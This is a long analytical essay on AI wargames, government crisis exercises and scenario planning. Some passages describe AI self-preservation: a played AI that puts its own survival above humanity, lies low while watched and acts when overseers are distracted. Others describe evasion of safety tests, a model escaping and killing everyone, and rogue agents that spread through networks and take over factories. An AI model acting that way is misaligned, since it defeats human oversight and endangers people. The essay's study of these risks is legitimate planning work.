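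Kokotajlo got a slightly more hopeful answer by asking people directly. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, reports a show of hands he took among about a hundred people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. The typical answer was that the company would be about three months ahead and would give up a third of that lead, or about one month. The laboratory in Karnofsky's example needs at least twelve months.

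Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Teams that had played well for hours often learned only near the end, when it was too late to respond, that someone had stolen their work. This supports Karnofsky's view that security matters in many scenarios, and it supports starting security work early. The frequency of the thefts is weaker evidence, because cyber power is one of the game's basic scores and the technology tree contains cyber weapons, so players naturally use them.

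The facilitators found that military build-ups could be less destabilising than cyber build-ups, perhaps because everyone can see them, while a team can accumulate cyber power in secret. If this is right, a government that strengthens its cyber forces to protect a laboratory may want to let its rivals know roughly what it is doing.

In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI development without stopping it. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to keep it from finishing. Watching this made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western countries, because they thought this far better than a global catastrophe.

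American elections also disrupted the games. They took place every two turns, with a die roll that took account of events in the game, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to break agreements and end badly for the world. China, by contrast, was relatively consistent and tended to invest in safety. Both findings depend on how people played the roles. The study reports that even American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties, and that many players, most of them from Europe and the United States, were less comfortable playing China. Their play may reflect how Western people interested in AI safety imagine the Chinese government, which is of little help in predicting what that government would do.

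### An AI at the table

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one player acts as the AI. The AI researcher Steven Adler describes taking this role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The other players, about a dozen in all with Adler, included an American president, a chief of staff, and a man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months. A facilitator from the team behind *AI 2027* ran the session, and AI's abilities grew at the pace of that scenario.

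Adler played the AI, and dice determined what it wanted. The result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. In Intelligence Rising, misalignment is mostly decided by a roll at the end, after which the facilitator tells the players whether they survived. In the game Adler played, a misaligned AI is an opponent played by a person, who can lie low while the other players are watching and act when they are busy with one another. This lets players practise against a misaligned system, but only one as clever as the person playing it. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than he did.

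Thomas Kwa played in two sessions of this exercise that started from different assumptions about governments. In one, which resembled plan A, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participants expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the cautious and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The American companies and the other players behaved roughly as people expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

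Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. America has more computing power and more influence abroad. If it proposes a pause and China refuses, America can resume a race it is likely to win, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the session with the cautious American government, China could not even get economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal. A cautious China, by contrast, has nothing to offer an American government that is ahead and does not fear losing control of AI, even if China puts all its resources into safety and catching up.

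Two sessions are limited evidence that it matters which government is cautious. If the humans have an even chance of winning either way, they would still win the American session and lose the Chinese one a quarter of the time. If they instead win 90% of games with a cautious America and 20% with a cautious China, this result would occur 72% of the time. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should end up about 74% confident in the second. If the humans had won all of five American sessions and lost all of five Chinese ones, the result would have had only about a one in a thousand chance of occurring under even odds.

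The AI's goals depended partly on chance, so it could also have been more dangerous in one session than in the other. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively in "Optimal China". That session began only about nine months before superintelligence, and an earlier start might have given China time to find allies or build up its computing power.

The comparison also lacks a session in which neither government was especially cautious. If the AIs win that session just as easily, China's caution made no difference. If they win faster, or leave people with less, China's caution may have helped, even though it didn't save anybody. A fourth session, with both governments cautious, would show whether America needs China to cooperate or only to be weaker.

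Still, anyone can examine Kwa's bargaining argument without trusting the score. It depends on America having the larger share of computing power, so it would weaken if China caught up. For now, it is consistent with Kokotajlo's advice that America should regulate its own companies first. It also suggests that someone advising the Chinese government should start by looking for something America wants, because a better safety record may not be enough to persuade America to negotiate.

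"Optimal China" also produced details that would be useful in a written scenario. The AI sought power but accepted some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. During a power struggle at one laboratory, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the AI's standing instructions. Taiwan became more important when missiles destroyed many data centres. If a month of Taiwan's chip production adds 3% to the world's computing power, it would add 12% after strikes destroyed three quarters of that power.

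### What the rules and the facilitator decide

Some of the patterns in Intelligence Rising follow directly from its design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments react slowly and companies outpace them, but they also explain that they built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments took the initiative. The result is still informative, because the government teams could have taken the initiative and mostly failed to. But a game that gave governments five actions a turn instead of two might have produced more capable governments.

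The study also finds that China nationalises its AI companies more easily than America does. When the American team tries it, the facilitator makes it pass extra tests, which stand for opposition in Congress or lawsuits by the company. These obstacles are realistic, but the game isn't evidence that they exist, because its designers put them there. By contrast, the Chinese government team and the Chinese company regularly chose to sit at the same table and plan their moves together without being told to.

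The safety rolls also affect the results. In many games, several teams reach transformative AI on the last turn, each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe. If each of three teams has an 80% chance of a safe system, the chance that all three are safe is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the world would be much better off if only one team deployed. But the real risks might not be independent. Three laboratories that use the same alignment method could all succeed or all fail, and in the extreme case the chance that all three systems are safe would be 80%, the same as for one. A player who concludes that the number of developers matters enormously may therefore be relying on the game's assumption that the risks are independent.

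The designers originally made AI advance faster in the exercise than they expected it to in reality, to convince players that progress might surprise them. They were dismayed when the faster pace turned out to be the more accurate forecast.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a 2025 game in Paris among 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator, Gruetzemacher, told the players that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. When no team spent anything on safety research, he warned them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and killed everyone. The players made the reckless choices themselves, but Gruetzemacher decided how dangerous those choices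 were. TIME notes that the designers' belief in imminent and probably dangerous AI is "baked into the game's rules", and that they readily admit the game is a flawed tool for prediction. Gruetzemacher wanted the players to leave with a visceral sense of how quickly things can go wrong, and a game that ended in a treaty would have served that aim less well.

A facilitator also has to rule quickly. After the game with the Singapore Agreement, Gruetzemacher thought a dice roll should have determined whether Alphabet could hide its research from the American government, but the move had caught him off guard. A player in the AI Futures Project's exercise, which takes six hours or more, similarly wished that inventive strategies got an accurate response instead of whatever the game master had time to think of. This is a problem for anyone looking for good moves, because the moves nobody planned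 are a main reason to play, and the facilitator is least prepared for them.

Running more games with the same people does little to correct this. The three facilitators regularly exchanged lessons, so one facilitator's idea about how China would respond could spread to the others' games. The study acknowledges this problem, the facilitators' similar backgrounds and the narrow range of players, and calls for other teams to build their own games. RAND has built one about human-level AI and relations between states, which it describes in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025).

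An easier check is to replay the same situation with one rule changed. Someone testing whether security is a common action point could remove the rule that a lead in cyber power wins the game, have a different facilitator decide how thefts turn out, and see whether the teams that protected their model weights still do better.

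## Exercises in which governments face an AI crisis

In Intelligence Rising, the players' decisions produce the crisis, so no two games are quite alike. RAND runs exercises in which it writes the crisis beforehand. Different groups take turns advising the US President about the same events, and RAND compares what they asked for.

The format comes from an older RAND series called "The Day After...", which began with studies of nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six sessions held in 1995, in which participants faced an information-warfare crisis during a conflict between Iran and the United States. The new series is called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, although experts disagree about the definition. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52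 sessions in its first year or so, using nine scenarios. The sessions took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, with about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

### A two-hour meeting

The Principals Committee of the National Security Council consists of the cabinet secretaries and other senior officials who advise the president on security. In the exercise, 10 to 16 people play its members, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. The players do not have to prepare. They defend the interests of their assigned office but need not imitate the real officials who have held it.

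In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a crisis, using intelligence reports and public information. The members ask questions, discuss the options their staffs have drawn up and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and the members repeat the process and reassess their first recommendation. Some groups then "backcast", which means working backwards from the crisis to find what someone could have done earlier to prevent it or limit the damage.

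The crisis is set 12 to 18 months after the session, in a world otherwise like the present. The scenarios therefore resemble Karnofsky's nearcasts, but they do not always involve transformative AI.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the series in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They think the effects of AGI are potentially so large and so hard to foresee that the American government is unlikely to handle them mainly through policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want to find out what officials in a crisis would wish they had prepared. Notetakers record the judgments that most shaped the discussion, the capabilities participants wanted, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished they had ready. The notes include needs that participants only implied, which leaves RAND's analysts some room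 for interpretation.

These exercises have no dice or opposing team. Since RAND writes the second turn in advance, the crisis gets worse no matter how wisely the committee acted in the first. The results show what experienced people ask for in a crisis, but not whether it would have helped.

### Responding without knowing who attacked

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. At first the committee does not know who is responsible. A week later it learns that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computer systems everywhere and have begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

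RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at principal level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session consisted of 11 officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

In the first turn, the participants' recommendations depended on who or what they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work closely with China at once to lock down networks before the AI could spread, which the United States could hardly do while mobilising against China.

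An example with invented numbers shows why the participants cared so much about identifying the attacker correctly. Suppose the right response scores 10, a wrong one scores 0, and taking only the precautions that make sense whoever attacked scores 5. The committee should then act on its best guess about the attacker if that guess is more than 50% likely to be right. But a mistaken mobilisation against a nuclear power could be far worse than doing nothing. If a wrong response scores −10 instead, a guess with probability *a* of being right has an expected score of 20*a* − 10, which exceeds 5 only when *a* is above 75%. Better investigators would help in either case, but until they report, the precautions are often the best choice.

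The participants found several precautions of this kind, which they called "no-regret" options:

- strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The label slightly overstates the case for these precautions. Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who depends on it, and the regret would be zero only if the precautions were the best response to every attacker. "Robust" is a more accurate term. The precautions resemble common action points, but they recur across several explanations of one event rather than across several scenarios.

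All four groups also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could. Nobody knew which systems were most vulnerable. For a list of infrastructure to protect, participants used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors, which was too general to help them decide what to unplug. Private companies build and run most of the machines, and some of these companies are abroad. Some participants suggested building physical off-switches into machines, since an attacker who controls the software might disable any other kind. Two groups worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

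By the second turn, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would disable the electronics of everyone nearby as well as the target's. One group noticed that its plans for coordinating with companies and allies relied on telephone and computer networks that the AI had probably compromised.

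Every group said that a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before the crisis, would have helped. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the confusion. A government could want both, but the same Chinese officials would receive the threat and the request for help, so the order of the messages would matter a good deal.

The two groups that discussed the public agreed that the government had to tell people something, but they disagreed about what. Some participants wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed in order to recover.

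Smith and colleagues present rapid attribution as a leading finding, but this finding partly results from the scenario, which leaves out the attacker's identity and lists attribution among the questions to discuss. The participants' view that the best responses exclude one another is more informative, because it explains why a government could not do a bit of everything while it waited for investigators to identify the attacker.

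### Judging a claim to have built AGI

Two Moonshots is closer to the deployment problem. In its scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support. The committee is in the position of a government that Magma has approached for help.

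Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report the results of six runs in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Much in the scenario depended on whether the technical claims were true. The 12-month Chinese timetable implies a claim about what AI can soon do. The American company makes such a claim openly and has an obvious interest in the government believing it. The participants wanted the government to understand the most advanced AI well enough to judge such claims, at home and abroad.

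They also debated what was holding the American companies back. Many recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures would all speed up American AI whether or not anyone had learned to align it.

The committee members then had to judge what would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, and would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. They also took some options more seriously that could have made a military crisis with China more likely. How much time they thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI. Someone who means a system that scores well on a test may expect years of work ahead, while someone who means a system that can rapidly improve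 itself may expect a few weeks.

Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. These two positions are essentially Karnofsky's competition and caution frames, and the exercise did nothing to reconcile them.

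All of them might still support a government team that can test whether the company's claim is true, but they would use the result differently. If the team confirmed the claim, one member would want to help the company go faster, and another would want to call Beijing. Even if the system passed every threshold, the test would not show whether its owner will keep the lead, which was the question that divided them most. Predd and colleagues report that participants also wanted a way to assess this quickly. That would be much harder, because it requires forecasting how fast a rival could copy or overtake the system, as well as measuring what the system can do.

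### Restricting a model or preparing for its misuse

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts, the largest of the three published American sets. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

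The participants' advice again depended on judgments they could not settle during the exercise. If AI only makes existing biological threats somewhat worse, a government can extend the measures it already has, but if AI changes who can make biological weapons, those measures may protect against the wrong people. Participants also had to decide whether to restrict AI models, which would affect legitimate scientists and companies too, or to concentrate on particular groups that might misuse them. Finally, they had to consider when a rival's pursuit of such a weapon would justify threats or escalation.

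Their first priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, to detect outbreaks quickly. A country can use these systems whichever view of AI turns out to be right, and against natural diseases too. People who disagree about the cause of a danger but have to make joint recommendations might be expected to choose such a measure. They also wanted better monitoring of who was acquiring the weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

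*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that tested how much a government could achieve by restricting a model. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each of three sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

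In the first turn, criminals are using an advanced model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so it can put pressure on the company. The second turn introduces a competing model with the same abilities, few safeguards and openly published weights. The government has no similar leverage over people who run their own copies of this model.

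The open release removes most of the value of a deal with FlowGPT's developer, because criminals can switch to the other model. Stronger defences for hospitals or power stations remain useful because they protect against attacks using either model. A government that had practised only the first turn might have put nearly all its effort into dealing with the developer.

Besides the misuse of open-weight models, officials in the exercises argued about when a growing number of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. They spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and afterwards wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. These would work like the signposts in assumption-based planning. A government might decide that it will convene the cabinet if attacks close three hospitals in a week. It would have to choose that number during a quiet period, when a low threshold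 looks alarmist.

The officials also had no independent way to measure the risk from FlowGPT, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer was awkward in any case, because it meant damaging an asset the government considered strategic and admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

That problem could also arise in Two Moonshots, where the American company asks for government support. If Washington agreed, it might later be in the same position as the European cabinets. Shamir and colleagues note that public funding and procurement can give a government leverage to obtain information. But funding also gives ministers a reason not to use that leverage. It would be sensible for a government to secure access for independent testers before paying, while it can still easily refuse support.

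Participants proposed many ways to protect infrastructure, from restricting access to the model to staging mock attacks on important systems. National agencies had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. The American participants in Robot Insurgency had the same trouble with their list of things to unplug.

The officials debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks with only a few trusted countries or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Wider sharing helps more potential victims protect themselves, but it may also show attackers what the defenders know. The officials wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiating during the crisis was too slow.

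They also discussed how to use the crisis to obtain money and political support for lasting improvements. That plan is reasonable if someone has already listed what to ask for. Otherwise, the money may go to whatever would have stopped the last attack.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

In RAND's scenarios, the committee eventually learns what has happened, or at least what kind of thing is attacking. An exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed more emphasis on uncertainty. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the session, held in April 2025 alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University's school of international affairs in Washington.

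The exercise began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure, then the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They had to decide how to check the intelligence, how to contain the system and what response would be proportionate and legal.

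The scenario combines elements of Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots, which makes the decision harder than in either one. A government that believes it is facing a loss of control should want the laboratory to stop and may want China's help. But if China is about to reach AGI, many of the same officials will want the laboratory to continue, so one piece of unreliable intelligence could reverse their advice.

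A participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that covered every threat. If so, governments have more reason to look for preparations that serve several plans, such as a team that can tell them whether a laboratory has lost control.

RAND's exercises follow a script, so the Chinese government in them never surprises the participants. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried using an AI agent as the opponent. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group from two House committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. This may avoid some of the guesswork of Westerners who play China, but the operations the agent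 learned from had all been detected, and the Chinese government has presumably carried out others that were not.

### Which needs recur

Smith and colleagues plan to look for capabilities and playbooks that would be useful in several of RAND's scenarios, which is nearly the same as Karnofsky's search for common action points. Girven also promises a synthesis, and lists Cyber Surprise among the scenarios still to be reported. The table below roughly compares the published findings. An asterisk means participants disagreed about what to do or left the choice open, and a dash means the need is not among the main findings.

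| Need | Robot Insurgency | Two Moonshots | Viral Uplift | European exercises | Institute for Security and Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding what happened** (5 of 5) | Who attacked, and whether on purpose | Whether claims about AGI are true | Early warning of outbreaks | Independent tests of the model; agreed thresholds | Checking ambiguous intelligence |
| **A channel to the companies** (3 of 5) | Coordinated shutdowns; help from laboratories | A framework for working with developers | – | Regular information from developers | – |
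| **Legal authority and procedure** (3 of 5) | Rules of engagement for a rogue AI | Bypassing normal procedures* | – | – | Legal limits on a response* |
| **Allies and rivals** (4 of 5) | Fast cooperation, including with China | Outpace China or come to terms with it* | When to threaten or escalate* | Quick joint action; whom to share intelligence with* | – |
| **Security** (3 of 5) | Stronger infrastructure, backups, safe communications | – | Counterintelligence | Reviews of cyberdefences | – |
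| **Technical options** (5 of 5) | Targeted shutdown; counterattack* | Money, energy and data for laboratories* | Restrict models or pursue particular groups* | Limits on access to the model* | Containment* |
| **Informing the public** (2 of 5) | Public messages; a role for civilians* | – | – | Practical advice for those most exposed | – |

In every exercise, participants needed to understand what was happening, and few seem to have disputed this. In every exercise they also wanted some technical means of acting on the AI or its developers, but each time they left at least part of the choice open. Officials can more easily agree to find out more, because each can expect the facts to support her own view, and nobody has to give way until the facts are known.

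The count of five out of five also overstates how often the same action recurs in the first row, because the entries share a label but are quite different things. A network that detects outbreaks can't judge whether a company has built AGI, and an expert in tracing cyberattacks may be little help with a pandemic.

A government team that can examine an AI model quickly and independently is a stronger candidate. The team would help trace the agents in Robot Insurgency, test the company's claim in Two Moonshots and measure the risk from FlowGPT. It would probably also help establish whether the laboratory in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise had lost control. Its use in Viral Uplift is less clear, because the virus has already escaped. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a report on AI in cyberattacks also from RAND, recommends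 expanding the government's AI expertise and access.

Such a team has to exist before the crisis. Participants in Robot Insurgency pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, and the scenario allows only a week between its two turns. Some suggested an arrangement to borrow experts from the AI laboratories instead. That would be quicker to set up, but in Two Moonshots the borrowed experts might work for the company whose claim they were checking, or for one of its competitors.

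A standing channel to the companies is the next best candidate. It costs little and supports other things governments need, such as the team of testers, who would have to get the model from somebody. In the second turn of the European exercises, though, it would reach only the developer of the open model, not the people who had already downloaded it.

Some of the missing preparations are for companies to make. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research. They recommend that leading developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI in risky settings set up formal routes for reporting danger upwards. Smaller companies could start by naming an executive responsible for AI, listing where they use it and making sure that people can override it in important applications. If enough companies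 did this, a government in the Robot Insurgency scenario could ask them which machines to switch off, instead of starting from a list of economic sectors. Cibralic and colleagues also want large buyers, investors and insurers to make safety a condition of doing business, which might persuade companies to make these preparations before a crisis.

Readers can learn little about priorities from the table, because participants give up nothing by requesting more. Robot Insurgency alone produced seven capabilities and five playbooks, and a committee member who thinks of an eighth capability has no reason to leave it out. Intelligence Rising forces players to choose by limiting their actions. RAND could do the same by giving each group a fixed budget to divide among preparations before the first briefing.

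Smith and colleagues propose another test, in which some groups in future runs start with a capability that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid attribution. If these groups make much the same recommendations as groups without it, the capability was worth less than people thought. The test would also help correct for the columns' shared origin. Four of the five come from RAND, use the same format and share several authors, so their analysts may tend to notice the same needs.

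Robot Insurgency and the European exercises also use "security" differently from Karnofsky's list, where it meant protecting model weights. In these exercises it mostly means protecting hospitals, power stations and communications from AI that somebody else controls or that nobody controls. The main findings of Two Moonshots do not include protecting the weights either, although the company in that exercise says it has AGI, and stealing its model might be the quickest way for China to meet a 12-month deadline.

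The format probably accounts for some of this. A committee that meets the day after a crisis begins can trace an attack or call another government, but it is too late to prevent a theft that took place months earlier, or to influence whether a laboratory trained a model or waited a year before using it. Groups that backcast can consider such steps, but RAND asks only some groups to backcast. These exercises are therefore a better source of advice about responding to a crisis than about the choices that lead to one.

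## Whether agreement across scenarios is a reason to act

Protecting model weights helps in many of the scenarios people have written, and a government team able to test AI models would help in most of the crisis exercises. Neither fact shows that anyone should pay for these things now. That takes an argument with at least five premises:

1. The scenarios cover the possibilities that matter for the decision.
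2. The analyst has judged correctly what would help in each scenario.
3. The agreement is independent, so each scenario adds some evidence and does not just repeat one author's opinion.
4. The thing that recurs is one action, and not several actions with the same name.
5. Taking the action now does not make the bad scenarios likelier.

If all five premises are true, the actor has a good reason to take the action now, provided its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. There is a serious objection to each premise.

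### A future in which AI is a normal technology

Most scenarios about transformative AI assume that the world changes within a few years of AI reaching a certain level of ability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. If they are right, a large and varied set of scenarios can still miss the most likely future.

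"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so it still treats AI as important. It distinguishes new AI methods from the products built with them, and both from people's use of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but the paper predicts that the large economic effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. American factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

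On this view, the deployment problem as Karnofsky described it hardly arises. A laboratory might train its virtual scientist in three months, but the world would then spend years working out how to use it, which would give people time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem and call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk.

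The view that AI is a normal technology makes some precautions against superintelligence unnecessary and turns others into mistakes. One such precaution is nonproliferation, or limiting how many people can get powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. If superintelligence is coming, governments may want there to be only a handful of developers so that they can watch them all. If AI is a normal technology, the main dangers are inequality, concentrated power and misuse, and having so few developers makes several of these worse. When many products rely on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Open models spread power and help defenders, but they could also put an uncontrollable system beyond anyone's reach. A policy on openness is therefore unlikely to become a common action point, however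 many scenarios the analyst writes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also look for robust policies, meaning ones that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They favour resilience, a society's ability to cope with harm wherever it comes from. They call three groups of resilience policies "no regret". The first protects institutions such as the free press, the second builds technical expertise in government and elsewhere, and the third prepares specific defences such as early-warning systems. A fourth group, which includes open models and competition among regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue this group cautiously and be ready to change course. Being ready to change course is a weak safeguard for open models, since nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

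They returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. But openly available models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions can delay misuse by only months, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could eliminate even that delay. They prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, and paying experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids. Governments have done so little of this, they explain, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by himself. A policy can thus do well in every scenario on paper and still fail because the government isn't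 competent enough to carry it out.

The obvious reply is to add the missing scenario, much as open release became a fifth scenario for the government that had four. This takes some care, because a future in which AI stops improving differs from one in which AI improves quickly but people adopt it slowly. Augmented Growth, from the British officials' set, comes closer to the second, because people in it stay involved in most work despite very capable AI.

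In another criticism, *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The electricity example shows how long people take to rearrange factories, so it is less informative about a technology that might do some of the rearranging itself.

The two camps agree about what would settle their disagreement. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they wrote together for Asterisk in 2025, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* team agrees that AI will be a normal technology until roughly that point. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their own view will have failed or stopped being useful. Three members of the *AI 2027*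 team gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, because they think AI will first have to learn from long experience in the real world.

A government deciding today therefore has to prepare for a long period in which AI is a normal technology, which may or may not end abruptly. Scenarios that begin at the abrupt end cover only part of what it must prepare for. The omission does little harm when the government is deciding whether to hire people who understand AI, but a great deal when it is deciding who may build it.

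### How detail distorts judgment

The analyst must also judge each scenario well, and a detailed story makes this harder. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

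The suspension and an invasion together cannot be likelier than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. But the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion, more than three times as high. For a 30% fall in American oil consumption, the average was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in the oil price. In both cases the added event offered a reason for the other one, which made the combination easier to believe.

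An analyst looking for the best move takes the scenario as given, but she can still make this mistake when she estimates what would happen within it. In the waiting model, with the original invented numbers, the laboratory should wait unless the chance that a rival overtakes it is above two thirds. Suppose a careful estimate would be 40%. If the scenario describes a theft, a rival's sleepless engineers and a minister demanding results by June, the analyst may well put the chance at 70% and advise the laboratory to build at once.

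Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A plan with twenty independent ways to fail, each with a 3% chance, fails about 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). None of those failures would make a convincing story on its own, so the analyst may leave them all out.

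Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, spent about 20 years measuring how well political experts predict events. The experts barely did better than chance, according to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. But open-minded, self-critical experts, whom Tetlock called foxes, consistently beat the more doctrinaire hedgehogs. Foxes also changed their minds more after a surprise, moving about 59% as far as probability theory required, compared with only 19% for hedgehogs, according to *Expert Political judgment*, a set of teaching notes on the book.

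For the same book, Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about the futures of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. The experts split broad outcomes into more detailed ones and judged the probability of each. As they imagined more ways for things to happen, they assigned higher probabilities, until those for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The foxes were more prone to this than the hedgehogs. So scenarios may most easily mislead foxes, who take many possibilities seriously and are the people one would most want to write scenarios.

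Other studies are more encouraging. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that working with scenarios led people to widen the ranges they gave for uncertain quantities, which is useful because such ranges are usually too narrow. In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published field experiments in which experienced professionals judged long-term investments. Using several scenarios did not make the professionals more or less confident overall. They thought better of an investment after seeing it do well in a scenario and worse of it after seeing it do badly, and they came to prefer more flexible options. This is roughly how people searching for common action points ought to behave. The experiments don't show that the professionals judged the investments correctly, and a badly written scenario would presumably have changed their judgments too.

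There is also some evidence that a little training helps. In a large forecasting tournament, the organisers trained people for less than an hour a year, either in probability or in building scenarios. *Better forecasting* describes this training as a rare exception, because there is otherwise limited evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases. The scenario course covered drivers of change and best and worst cases, but it also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%. The tournament is therefore stronger evidence for combining scenarios with arithmetic than for using scenarios alone.

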